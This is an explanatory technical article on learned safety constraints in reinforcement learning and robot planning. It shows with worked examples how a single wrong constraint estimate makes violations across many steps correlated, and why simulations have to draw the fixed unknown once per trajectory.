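# Correlated safety violations from uncertainty about a learned constraint

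## Learned constraints and safety guarantees over many steps

In reinforcement learning and robot planning, a safety constraint is a rule that forbids certain states or actions, such as driving too close to the car ahead or moving a robot arm into a shelf. The agent looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward without breaking the rule. Engineers can often write the rule down, but when nobody can state it exactly, an algorithm may estimate it from examples of acceptable behaviour or from people's judgements. The result is a learned constraint. If a learned constraint is wrong, an agent that relies on it for a hundred steps repeats the same error at every step where that part of the constraint matters. Violations that stem from a shared error tend to occur together, so methods that treat the risk at each step separately can misjudge how likely a violation is and how many occur at once.

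The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and a transition rule that may involve chance determines the next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and the horizon T is the number of steps in it. The constrained version adds a cost function c, which scores harm separately from reward. In the simplest case, c is 1 for a forbidden state or action and 0 otherwise.

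### Learning a constraint from demonstrations

The rule for merging safely onto a motorway is hard to write down because the right gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer such a rule from an expert's behaviour. It assumes that the expert maximised a known reward while obeying an unknown constraint, and it searches for a constraint that would explain the expert's behaviour. In a grid world, for example, an agent with no constraint heads straight for the goal, while the expert took a detour. The algorithm marks cells on the straight path as forbidden, computes the best path again, compares it with the expert's, and repeats until the two agree.

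A common statistical version supposes that the expert picks a trajectory τ with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward r(τ), among the trajectories that the constraint C allows:

p(τ | C) = e^r(τ) / Z(C), where Z(C) is the sum of e^r(τ′) over all allowed trajectories τ′.

Forbidding a trajectory that the expert never took removes a term from Z(C), which makes the demonstrations more probable, by an amount that grows with the trajectory's reward. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a direct path has a reward of 10 and a detour has a reward of 9, and the expert always takes the detour. If the constraint allows both paths, the formula gives the detour a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, and ten detours in a row a probability of about two in a million. If the constraint forbids the direct path, the detour is certain. Ten demonstrations therefore favour forbidding the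 direct path over allowing both by a factor of about 500,000.

If there were a third path worth only 2, the expert would almost never take it, even if it were allowed. Assuming that it is also forbidden makes the ten demonstrations less than 1% more probable, so a learner that started out 50% confident that this path is forbidden would end up 50.2% confident. Demonstrations give a learner a lot of information about constraints that kept the expert from a higher reward, but almost none about constraints that the expert had no reason to violate.

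Inverse optimal control, a related approach, has the same difficulty. It treats each demonstration as locally optimal and examines the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations that a constrained optimum satisfies. Where a path bends although a straighter one would better meet the objective, the constraint must be "tight", meaning that the path touches the limit. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, extract these tight points and the orientation of the boundary at each. At the remaining points of a demonstration, they can deduce only that the state was safe, not by what margin. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents a method with a similar asymmetry. It treats demonstrated state-action pairs as safe, leaves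 the safety of other states uncertain, and tries to keep the scores of undemonstrated behaviour below those of demonstrated behaviour.

Many constraints can fit the same data. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, point out that the set is often infinite, and that no plan for an arm in a cluttered home could be guaranteed safe unless the demonstrations had touched every obstacle. At one extreme, a learner can forbid everything that no expert visited, which explains the data but confines the robot to the experts' own paths. Many algorithms instead look for the smallest forbidden set that accounts for the experts' detours. This preference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the remaining space is safe. The learner will tend to permit a region that the expert had no reason to enter, whether it contains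 a pit or empty floor.

Recent methods try to gather information from beyond the demonstrated paths without letting a robot crash. One way is to choose the demonstrations, as Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) do in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*. Their learner picks the start and goal of the next demonstration so that the expert's route will probably touch the boundary where the learner is least certain. On three simulated vehicle tasks, the learned constraints classified 99.6% to 100% of sampled points correctly, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% with randomly chosen demonstrations. The difference was mainly near the edges of obstacles.

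Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn a constraint from a fixed set of safe demonstrations. They fit a model of how the robot moves, simulate small variations on what the expert did, and keep the variations that would have earned more reward. If the expert was optimal, each of these variations must break the constraint at some point, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it. The simulated sequences therefore provide examples of forbidden behaviour without a robot having to carry it out. This reasoning is strictly valid only if the expert is globally optimal and the dynamics model is perfect, and Zhang and colleagues do not expect either condition to hold exactly in practice.

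In their tests on a maze task called Disk, a planner with the true constraint never violated it. With their learned constraint, the robot was in violation for 8% of its steps, compared with 14% for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also trains on data from possibly unsafe policies. So the 8% seems to come from errors in the learned constraint.

Another of their tests reduces the constraint to a single number. A simulated walking robot, BlockedAnt, must not go below position −3.0 along a track. From one expert trajectory, a KKT-based method put the limit at −2.05, while a version of ICSDICE put it at −3.99. The KKT-based estimate rules out about one unit of safe ground; the ICSDICE estimate permits about one unit of forbidden ground, and an agent that trusted it would be wrong in the same way on every visit. (On a similar task, HalfCheetah, the KKT-based method came within 0.02 of the truth,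 so errors of this size are not inevitable.)

### Learning a constraint from human feedback

People can often judge a run that they could not perform themselves. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) learns a safety constraint from such judgements. Each label marks a whole run, or the run up to some point, as acceptable or not, without identifying the step at fault. The method assumes that nothing later in the run can undo a violation. A neural network assigns each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the estimated probability that the run is still free of violations. A factor near 1 means that the step barely lowered this probability, and a factor far below 1 marks a step that probably caused a violation. Training adjusts the factors until the products agree with the labels. An ordinary constrained learning algorithm can then use the negative logarithm of each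 factor as the cost of that step.

On a simulated driving task, CarCircle1, this approach used about 4,000 labelled runs to produce policies with an average cost of 11.3, under the benchmark's limit of 25. A simpler estimator, given no more information about the constraint, used 12,000 labelled runs and produced policies with an average cost of 28.2. These labels came from a simulator with access to the true cost. The test with a human labeller used only 100 labelled runs per trial, on one task. The approach also has a coverage problem, because the agent's behaviour shifts as its policy improves and Low and colleagues have to keep collecting labels for the new behaviour.

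Safe reinforcement learning has a counterpart for language models. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) cites Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes a model on human feedback to keep it helpful while making its text less harmful.

### Uncertainty about the constraint and randomness in the world

Uncertainty about what the constraint is is epistemic, meaning that it concerns something fixed but unknown. A speed limit, for example, has one value whether or not the robot knows it, and more data can narrow the range of candidates. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from new randomness at each step, such as a gust of wind or sensor noise. More data can improve an estimate of how strong the gusts are, but the next gust is still random.

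Bayesian methods express epistemic uncertainty as a posterior, the probability distribution over possible constraints after the learner has seen the data. In the method of Chou, Ozay and Berenson, the learner starts with a prior distribution, rules out every constraint under which the demonstrations would not have been locally optimal, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

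Other methods represent the posterior less completely. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) replaced a single best estimate with a posterior over candidate constraints, which they represented by a probability distribution for each state-action pair. Unlike a posterior over whole constraints, these separate distributions don't specify whether mistakes at one state and the next are correlated, which matters for long trajectories.

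### Per-step, trajectory-level and cumulative requirements

With the constraint uncertain, a demand that the agent never violate it may leave no workable plan, and designers settle for a stated probability instead. A requirement of this sort is a chance constraint. Its weaker form, a per-step guarantee, applies to each step taken separately:

P(violation at t) ≤ δ for each t = 1, …, T.

A trajectory-level guarantee covers the whole run at once:

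P(violation at any t ≤ T) ≤ Δ.

In the formulations that Wachi and colleagues review, the constraint is known, and the probability of safety is taken over the randomness of the environment and the policy. For a learned constraint, it must also be taken over the posterior for the constraint. Chou, Ozay and Berenson do this when they require a plan to be safe from start to finish with probability at least 1 − ε. Wachi and colleagues call this kind of requirement on a whole trajectory a joint chance constraint and describe it as hard to solve directly. Most work therefore relies on extra assumptions or on approximations, such as adding up the risks of individual steps.

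Much of safe reinforcement learning uses neither guarantee. It limits the expected cumulative cost:

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ ξ,

often with later costs discounted. The form is popular partly because it matches the way the field already handles reward, so existing algorithms carry over. If c is 1 for a violating step and 0 otherwise, this requirement caps the average number of violating steps per run, and that can be a very different thing from making violations rare. Under a cap of 25, a policy that commits exactly 20 violations in every single run is acceptable, although its probability of violating the constraint at some point is 100%.

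An average also doesn't show how violations are spread. Zhang and colleagues report the mean number of violating steps in episodes of 1,000 steps. On a walking task called Ant_ls, their own method averaged 2.8, while ICSDICE averaged 87.5 with a standard deviation of 117.0 across ten random seeds. A standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that a minority of the seeds contributed a large share of the violations.

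Low and colleagues convert a trajectory-level requirement into a cumulative one. They want at least 90% of runs to be acceptable (Δ = 0.1), so they require the expected sum of their learned costs to stay below −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so any policy that meets the cost limit also meets the 90% requirement, according to the network's estimates. The conversion may reject some policies that were good enough. Any errors in the network's estimates also carry over, because the costs and the estimated share of acceptable runs come from the same learned model.

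### An unknown speed limit

Suppose a robot must stay below a speed limit L in a corridor it shares with people. L isn't programmed into the robot, so it infers L from demonstrations. Its posterior for L is normal, with a mean of 1.0 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. The robot's controller then holds its speed at exactly 0.767 m/s for T = 100 steps, and the robot gets no signal during the run about whether that speed is too high.

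The robot is in violation at step t if L is below 0.767 m/s. That speed lies 0.233 m/s under the mean, which is 2.33 standard deviations, and a normal distribution has about 1% of its probability beyond that point:

P(violation at t) = P(L < 0.767) = Φ(−2.33) ≈ 0.01,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To rounding, then, the robot meets a per-step guarantee with δ = 0.01. The expected cumulative cost is easy to find as well. Expectations add up however the steps depend on one another, so with a cost of 1 per violating step the average is 100 × 0.01 = 1 violating step per run.

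Neither number determines the chance of at least one violation during a run. Both would be the same if the robot knew the limit but random gusts gave it an independent 1% chance of exceeding it at each step, because it would still average one violating step per run. What is the chance that the robot with the uncertain speed limit breaks it at least once in 100 steps?

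## How one wrong estimate ties violations together

The chance is about 1%. L has a single value for the whole run and the robot's speed never changes, so the comparison between them has the same result at every step. If L is above 0.767 m/s, the robot commits no violations. If L is below 0.767 m/s, all 100 steps are violations:

P(at least one violation) = P(L < 0.767) ≈ 0.01.

The robot that knows the limit but encounters random gusts faces 100 independent 1% risks of breaking it. It avoids all violations with probability 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so it breaks the limit at least once in about 63% of runs. The robot that is uncertain about the limit also averages one violation per run, but it has a 1% chance of committing 100 violations and otherwise commits none.

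### Deriving the correlation

Most systems lie somewhere between these two robots, because an agent can be unsure of the constraint and face random disturbances as well. To cover every mixture, write θ for the true constraint (in the corridor, θ is L), and let V_t be 1 if step t is a violation and 0 if it isn't. Suppose that the agent follows a fixed plan, and that for any given θ the remaining randomness arises afresh at each step. The violations are then independent given θ, with probabilities

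q_t(θ) = P(V_t = 1 | θ).

The agent doesn't know θ, so its own probability of a violation at step t is the average of q_t(θ) over the posterior, E[q_t(θ)]. For two different steps s and t, the chance that both are violations is q_s(θ)q_t(θ) for a given θ, and E[q_s(θ)q_t(θ)] after averaging over the posterior. The covariance is this joint probability minus the product of the separate ones:

Cov(V_s, V_t) = E[q_s(θ)q_t(θ)] − E[q_s(θ)] E[q_t(θ)] = Cov(q_s(θ), q_t(θ)).

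Violations at two steps are therefore correlated to the extent that uncertainty about θ moves their probabilities together. If the agent knew θ, q_s and q_t would be plain numbers and the covariance would be zero, as it is for the robot in the gusts. If every step has the same probability q(θ), the covariance is the variance of q(θ), which can't be negative, and the correlation is

ρ = Var(q(θ)) / (δ(1 − δ)), where δ = E[q(θ)].

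In the speed-limit example, q(θ) is either 0 or 1, so its variance is δ(1 − δ) and the correlation is 1.

The same averaging gives the chance of a run with no violations. For a given θ it is the product of the factors 1 − q_t(θ), and when all the steps share one rate q, the average over the posterior is E[(1 − q)^T]. Because (1 − q)^T is a convex function of q, Jensen's inequality gives

E[(1 − q)^T] ≥ (1 − δ)^T.

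The right-hand side is the chance of a clean run with independent steps. At a fixed per-step probability, then, uncertainty about a common rate can only lower the chance of at least one violation. The result also holds for steps with different risks if those risks all rise and fall together with one unknown quantity, as they do when a lower speed limit makes every step riskier. (Some condition of this kind is necessary. It is possible to construct three events that are positively correlated in pairs and still more likely than independent events to produce at least one occurrence.)

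As an example of a mixture, suppose better demonstrations shrink the standard deviation of the posterior for L from 0.1 to 0.071 m/s, but gusts add an independent normal error with the same standard deviation, 0.071 m/s, to the robot's speed at each step. The variances add, so the gap between the speed and the limit still has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, and the risk at each step is still about 1%. Averaging over L numerically gives a chance of about 23% that the robot breaks the limit at least once in 100 steps. The correlation between violations at any two steps is about 0.12.

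The assumption of independence given θ can fail too. If a gust lasts several steps, violations cluster even when the robot knows the limit exactly. The covariance then has an extra term, the average of Cov(V_s, V_t | θ) over the posterior. Better knowledge of the constraint would shrink the covariance of q_s and q_t but would not change how long gusts last.

### De Finetti's theorem

A theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that the assumption of an unknown violation rate common to all steps is quite general. Events are exchangeable if their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. In an exchangeable sequence of steps, violations at only steps 3 and 80 are exactly as likely as violations at only steps 14 and 15. De Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no events is a mixture of independent sequences. It behaves as if a rate q were drawn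 once from some distribution, and each step were then a violation independently with probability q.

An engineer who considers the steps of a long run exchangeable must therefore use a model in which all steps share one violation rate q, and only has to choose the distribution of q. Violations are independent in the special case where the engineer is certain of q. The steps of a real path through a building aren't exchangeable, because some places are riskier than others, so they require the more general q_t(θ).

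Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, illustrate the effect of that choice with a coin. One agent believes that each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. Another believes that the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails. Both give the next toss a 1/3 chance of tails, but the first agent gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1/3. Wen and colleagues point out that an unknown environment links future observations in this way even when they would be independent for an agent that knew the environment.

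### From independent steps to a fully shared error

A convenient distribution for an unknown rate is the beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters, α and β. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it to represent what a limited number of demonstrations leaves uncertain about the probability that a trajectory is safe. (In its example of a car changing lanes, that probability is the fraction of people who would judge the manoeuvre safe.)

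The mean of a beta distribution is α/(α + β), and for a fixed mean the distribution narrows as α + β grows. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the mean is 0.01, so the per-step risk is again 1%. The distribution is very lopsided, with about a two-thirds chance that the rate is below 0.1% and about a 2% chance that it is above 10%. An agent with this posterior is probably very safe but could be quite dangerous.

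The number of violations N in T steps then has a beta-binomial distribution:

P(N = k) = C(T, k) · B(k + α, T − k + β) / B(α, β),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T, and B is the beta function. For k = 0 the formula reduces to a product with one factor per step:

P(N = 0) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + T − 1)/(α + β + T − 1).

With the values above, this is 9.9/10 × 10.9/11 × … × 108.9/109 ≈ 0.783, so the chance of at least one violation is about 22%.

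The correlation between any two steps is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1) = 1/11, or about 0.09. The variance of the number of violations follows from it:

Var(N) = Tδ(1 − δ) × [1 + (T − 1)ρ] = 0.99 × (1 + 99/11) = 9.9.

The same variance formula covers independent steps, with ρ = 0, and a fully shared error, with ρ = 1. The average number of violations among runs that have any is the overall average divided by the chance of at least one, E[N]/P(N ≥ 1), because the other runs contribute nothing. For δ = 0.01 and T = 100, the three cases compare as follows:

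| Case | Correlation between steps | Expected violations | Chance of any violation | Variance of the count | Mean count if there is at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 0 | 1 | 63% | 0.99 | 1.6 |
| Rate drawn from Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.09 | 1 | 22% | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| Fully shared error | 1 | 1 | 1% | 99 | 100 |

A correlation of 0.09 sounds negligible, but it cuts the chance of any violation by almost two-thirds and multiplies the variance by ten. The reason is that each of the 100 steps is correlated with the 99 others. In the beta case, if one step is a violation, the probability of a violation at any other step is 10%, compared with 1% beforehand. (An agent that can observe its own violations could use this to revise its estimate of the rate during the run.)

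The gap between the cases widens as the number of steps grows. Over 1,000 steps, the expected number of violations is 10 in each case, but the chance of at least one is more than 99.99% with independent steps, about 37% with the beta-distributed rate, and still 1% with a fully shared error.

### Fewer bad runs, but worse ones

Whether this correlation is good or bad depends on how harm builds up. If a drone's first violation is a crash into a tree that ends its flight, only the chance of any violation matters. The shared error is far better by that measure because, at the same per-step probability, it leads to violations in 1% of trajectories on average, compared with 63% for independent risks.

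The shared error is worse when repeated violations do more damage than scattered ones. A person in the corridor may be able to step aside for a robot that is briefly too fast, but not for one that is too fast the whole way. If harm grew with the square of the number of violations, the expected harm would be about 2 for independent steps, 10.9 for the beta-distributed rate and 100 for the shared error. If harm were proportional to the number of violations, the expected harm would be the same in all three cases, but the harm in a particular run would be much harder to predict with a shared error.

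The same error also affects every robot that uses the estimate. Suppose a company installs the same learned speed limit in 100 robots, and each drives 100 steps. If gusts were the only problem, about 63 robots would break the limit at least once, and the fleet would commit about 100 violations in 10,000 steps. With the shared limit, there is a 99% chance that no robot commits any violation and a 1% chance that every robot is too fast at every step, for 10,000 violations. The average is 100 violations in both cases. A spare robot would not help, because it would have the same wrong limit.

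If each robot had learned its limit separately, from demonstrations with unrelated errors, there would be a 63% chance that at least one robot had the limit wrong, but almost no chance of a failure across the whole fleet. Separate learning therefore makes at least one failure more likely and a fleet-wide failure much less likely, just as independent steps do within a single trajectory.

The same is true of one robot that makes the trip every day. The 1% is the learner's probability that the robot's speed is above the true limit, not the share of its trips that will break the limit, which is either 0% or 100%.

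### What makes two steps share an error

The clearest case is a path that visits the same place twice. *Probabilistic Trajectory Planning for Static and Interaction-aware Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) describes a planner whose map gives each static obstacle a probability p of existing. As the planner extends a path, it multiplies the probability of no collision so far by 1 − p for each obstacle the new stretch would hit, skipping any obstacle that the earlier part of the path would already have hit. If the robot has driven through the spot once without a collision, the obstacle isn't there, so driving through again adds no risk.

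A related rule applies when the obstacle certainly exists but its position is uncertain. In *Generalizing Multi-Objective Search via Objective-Aggregation Functions*, Peer, Weiss and colleagues (2025) consider a robot arm that reaches for a milk carton in a crowded refrigerator. They surround each obstacle with nested regions called shadows, each containing the obstacle's true position with a stated probability. The risk from one obstacle is the maximum along the arm's path, which is set by the deepest shadow the path enters. They combine the risks from different obstacles as independent risks.

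In their example, the arm can take either of two routes to a halfway point, the first with a collision risk of 0.3 and the second with a risk of 0.2. From there, every path to the goal has a final stretch with a risk of 0.9. On the first route, the 0.3 comes from the same obstacle as the 0.9, so the total risk is still 0.9. On the second route, the 0.2 comes from a different obstacle, so the total risk rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, which makes this route the riskier one overall even though it looked safer at the halfway point.

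A planner that treated these risks as independent would get 0.93 for the first route and 0.92 for the second, and would wrongly choose the second. Adding the risks would give 1.2 and 1.1, which can't be probabilities because they exceed 1, and would lead to the same choice. To avoid this error, a planner has to track the risk from each obstacle separately as it builds a path. Peer and colleagues do this and use the combined risk to compare complete paths.

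Two steps can also share an error without sharing a state or an obstacle, if the learner generalises from one state to the other. The Gaussian-process method of Chou and colleagues makes this explicit. It treats the constraint as an unknown function g, with state x forbidden when g(x) > 0. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of states are jointly normal. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the values at two states vary together before any data. Chou and colleagues use a kernel under which the correlation falls with the distance d between two states as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale fitted to the data. After training data at states X, the covariance of g along a planned path Z is

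k(Z, Z) − k(Z, X) [k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, Z),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data and I is the identity matrix. The first term expresses how similar the model considers the states on the path, and the second subtracts what the data have already explained. Errors are therefore most widely shared among states that are close together and far from the demonstrations.

If a path visits two states far from any data, each with a 1% chance of being forbidden, the formula gives the chance that at least one of them is forbidden. This is about 1.5% when the states are half a length scale apart, 1.8% at one length scale, and 1.98% at two. If the risks were independent, it would be 1.99%.

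A robot that moves a centimetre per step through a region where ℓ is a metre is thus taking close to a single risk over dozens of steps. Dividing the same path into twice as many steps would barely change the true risk. An engineer who assumed an independent 1% risk at each step would calculate a total risk of 63% for 100 steps and 87% for 200, even though the path is the same.

The length scale ℓ is part of the model, however, and can be wrong. If ℓ is too long, the learner treats separate hazards as one, overestimates the correlation between violations and underestimates the chance of at least one violation.

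Large gaps in the demonstrations tend to strengthen the correlation. Liu and colleagues note that epistemic uncertainty in inverse constrained reinforcement learning arises at state-action pairs outside the training data, which consist of the expert's demonstrations and the trajectories of the learner's imitation policy. When a new task takes the agent across a region that neither the expert nor the imitation policy visited, the safety of many consecutive steps may depend on the same missing information.

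### Negative correlation

The covariance formula allows q_s and q_t to move in opposite directions. Suppose that an obstacle is in cell A or cell B, but not both. Whatever raises the risk at one cell then lowers it at the other, so the covariance is negative. The two violations can't both happen, so the chance that a path through both cells hits the obstacle is exactly the sum of the two risks.

*Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) gives an example in which a coin flip decides which of two places a square obstacle occupies. A path through both places is certain to hit the obstacle. If the two 50% risks were independent, the chance of a collision would be 75%, and if they came from a fully shared error, it would be 50%.

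With two cells and small risks, it makes little difference whether the risks are mutually exclusive or independent. If each risk is 1%, the chance of at least one violation is 2% when they are mutually exclusive and 1.99% when they are independent. Over many steps the difference can be large. Suppose exactly one of 100 floor tiles is off limits, the robot considers each tile equally likely to be the forbidden one, and its path crosses all of them. The per-step risk is 1% and the expected number of violations is 1, as in every row of the table. But the robot is certain to commit exactly one violation, so the variance of the count is zero.

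The tiles are exchangeable and negatively correlated, which the common-rate model doesn't allow. This doesn't contradict de Finetti's theorem, which applies to infinite sequences, because this sequence can't continue beyond the hundredth tile. The variance formula limits how negative the correlation can be in a long exchangeable sequence. A variance can't be negative, so 1 + (T − 1)ρ can't be either, and ρ must be at least −1/(T − 1). For 100 steps the limit is −1/99, which the tiles reach. The limit approaches zero as the horizon grows.

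Data can also produce negative correlation. Suppose a demonstration touches the boundary of the forbidden region at one point, so the learner knows g is zero there but not which side is forbidden. If g is positive on the left, it is probably negative on the right. For a Gaussian process in one dimension with the kernel above and no noise, the correlation between the values of g one length scale to either side of the point is about −0.37. Chou and colleagues also train their model on the direction in which g increases at such points. If the learner knows the slope of g as well as its value, the correlation becomes about +0.51, because the learner is still uncertain about how g curves, and curvature moves the values on both sides in the same direction.

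A path with lower risk at every step can be more likely to violate the constraint than one with higher risk. Wen and colleagues give an analogous example about films. A recommendation system has to pick two films so that a user of unknown taste enjoys at least one. Two of the films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the user, but the chance that the user likes neither is more than 10%. Two others have only a 50% chance each, but they appeal to opposite tastes, so the user is almost certain to like one of them. If each film is instead a step on a path, and "enjoys" becomes "violates", the path with a 50% risk at each step is almost certain to violate the constraint, while the path with a 62% risk at each step has a less than 90% chance of doing so.

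### What separate probabilities leave out

With a 1% risk at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one violation can be anywhere from 1%, if the error is fully shared, to 100%, if the violations are mutually exclusive. If a learner outputs only a separate probability for each state, we can't tell where in that range a path's risk falls.

According to *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), when an ordinary neural network gives each of two labels a 50% chance for an image, that prediction doesn't show why the network is uncertain. It may have learned that the image is ambiguous, or it may have seen too few images of that kind. The difference appears only when the network has to predict two labels for the same image jointly. The first label helps little in predicting the second if the image is ambiguous, but largely determines it if the network merely lacks data. For a learned constraint, the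 corresponding question is whether a violation at one step would make the learner expect another at the next.

Many planners estimate the risk of a whole trajectory by adding up the per-step risks or multiplying the per-step probabilities of safety. Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *CC-VPSTO*, note that both approaches ignore how uncertainty is correlated over time and may therefore over- or underestimate the joint risk. Their planner instead samples complete scenarios, such as possible motions of a box on a conveyor belt that a robot arm has to cross, and checks whether a violation occurs at any point in each one. The fraction of scenarios with a violation estimates the trajectory-level risk and reflects any correlation the scenarios contain.

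The same approach works for a learned constraint if each scenario uses one draw from the posterior and keeps it for every step. In the corridor, when a simulation draws L once per run, about 1% of runs contain a violation. Drawing a new L at every step gives the correct risk at each step, but it treats the unknown limit as if it varied randomly from step to step, and about 63% of runs then contain a violation.

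## Why errors from a fixed unknown do not average out

A simulation that draws a new speed limit at every step makes the robot in the corridor look much more likely to break the limit than it is. For a total that builds up over the run, such as a cost or a drift in position, the same mistake usually makes an agent look safer than it is, because errors redrawn at each step partly cancel out, while a fixed error keeps adding up.

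### Errors in a total

Suppose a delivery robot has learned from people's feedback how much it disturbs them at each step of a route. It estimates the disturbance at 0.5 per step, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation σ is 0.1. The route has T = 100 steps, so the robot predicts a total disturbance of 50. The limit is 53, which leaves a safety margin of 3.

The error in the total is the sum of the errors e_t at the individual steps. Its variance follows the same formula as the variance of the number of violations, with σ² in place of δ(1 − δ) and ρ again as the correlation between any two steps:

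Var(e₁ + … + e_T) = Tσ² × [1 + (T − 1)ρ].

Independent errors have ρ = 0, so the total error has a standard deviation of σ√T = 1. The margin is three standard deviations wide, so the chance of overrunning the budget is 1 − Φ(3), or about 0.13%. A shared error has ρ = 1, so the standard deviation is σT = 10. The same margin is only 0.3 standard deviations wide, so the chance of an overrun is 1 − Φ(0.3), or about 38%. The expected total is 50 in both cases, so they would look equally safe under a limit on expected cumulative cost.

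With a shared error, the robot would need a margin of 30 to bring the risk back down to 0.13%, so it would have to find a route with a predicted cost of 23.

The difference is larger on a longer route. Over 400 steps with the same margin per step, the total margin is 12. The sum of independent errors then has a standard deviation of 2, and the chance of an overrun falls to about one in a billion. If every step has the same error, the standard deviation of the sum is 40 and the chance is still 38%, as it would be for a route of any length.

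Even a weak correlation makes an overrun much more likely. On the 100-step route, the chance of an overrun is 1.7% with ρ = 0.01, about 12 times as high as with independent errors. It rises to about 17% with ρ = 0.09, the correlation in the earlier example of a beta-distributed violation rate.

The number of violations in a run is also a total over its steps. Suppose the operator of the robot in the corridor tolerates up to 10 violating steps per run. With independent 1% risks at each step, the chance of more than 10 violating steps is less than 1 in 100 million. With the uncertain speed limit, that chance is 1%, even though the robot is much less likely to commit any violation at all.

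These comparisons assume that the budget is above the predicted total. If the delivery robot's budget were 47, which is below the predicted total, independent errors would make an overrun almost certain, while a shared error would leave a 38% chance of staying within the budget.

The same arithmetic applies to drift in a predicted position. If a robot's sideways error has a standard deviation of 1 mm per step, independent errors put it about 10 mm off course after 100 steps, while a constant pull from a misaligned wheel puts it about 100 mm off. But a shared error can also cancel out. If the robot drives east for 50 steps, turns round and drives back, a wheel that pulled it north on the way out pulls it south on the way back. This removes the drift, whereas independent errors would still leave the robot about 10 mm off.

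In general, if an error of size e at step t changes the total by a_t × e, the standard deviation of the total is

σ × |a₁ + … + a_T| for a shared error, and σ × √(a₁² + … + a_T²) for independent errors.

For a cumulative cost every a_t is 1, so nothing cancels.

### Drawing the unknown once per trajectory

Engineers often estimate such risks by simulating many runs. *Confidence Regions for Simulations with Learned Probabilistic Models* (Lederer, Hao and Hirche) describes a procedure for a system with fixed unknown parameters and random noise. The procedure draws one set of parameters from the posterior for each run and redraws only the noise at each step.

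The common mistake is to draw the parameters inside the loop over steps. The code differs from the correct version by only a line or two, and checking any single step would not reveal the mistake, because the error at that step has the correct distribution. For the delivery robot, however, the simulation would give a 0.13% chance of an overrun instead of 38%, and simulating more runs would not correct the estimate.

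A Gaussian process has no finite list of parameters to draw, so Lederer and colleagues draw the value of the unknown function at the first state, add it to the data, and use the updated posterior to draw the value at the next state. Each simulated run is then consistent with a single function, and if it returns to an earlier state, the function has the same value there. They point out that independent draws at each state would produce a sequence of states that no fixed system could have generated.

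### Replacing an unknown parameter with Brownian motion

The same mistake occurs in continuous time. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *On the Problem of Reformulating Systems with Uncertain Dynamics*, criticise four papers from 2015 to 2021 on controlling systems with partly unknown dynamics. In their simplified version of the problem, the state x changes at the rate φ(x, u)θ, where u is the control input, φ is known, and θ is a vector of fixed but unknown parameters with a normal distribution. The four papers replace θ dt with

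θ̄ dt + B dW,

where θ̄ is the mean of θ, B is a square root of its covariance matrix, and W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of many small independent random steps. This turns an unknown constant into noise that changes at every instant.

To show that the two systems differ, Lew and colleagues use about the simplest example possible. Let x start at 0 and change at a constant unknown rate θ, which has a standard normal distribution. Then

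- with a fixed θ, x(t) = θt, which has the distribution N(0, t²);
- with Brownian motion, x(t) = W(t), which has the distribution N(0, t).

The standard deviation of x is t for the real system and √t for its Brownian replacement. With x in metres and t in seconds, the real system's is 100 m after 100 seconds and the replacement's is 10 m. Every possible path of the real system is a straight line, so a robot that is 20 m off course after 50 seconds will be 40 m off after 100. A Brownian path that is 20 m off course after 50 seconds is as likely to move back towards it as to drift further away.

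Suppose there is a wall 30 m to one side. The real system hits it within 100 seconds if θ is above 0.3, which has a probability of 38%. The Brownian version hits it with a probability of about 0.27%, which is twice its 0.13% chance of being beyond the wall at the end, because a Brownian path that reaches the wall is equally likely to finish on either side of it. The fixed unknown therefore makes at least one violation more likely in this example. This is consistent with the earlier result that a shared error makes at least one violation less likely, because that result holds the risk at each step fixed. Here the drift raises the risk at individual steps. After 100 seconds, the robot has a 38% chance of being beyond the wall with a fixed θ, compared with 0.13% with Brownian motion.

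The Brownian answer also depends on the unit of time. If we measure t in minutes, the standard deviation of the rate becomes 60 m per minute, and the Brownian spread over the same 100 seconds is 60 × √(100/60), or about 77 m. The real system's spread is 100 m in either unit. The Brownian version gives the same spread as drawing a new θ once per unit of time, so switching from seconds to minutes means fewer redraws over the same period.

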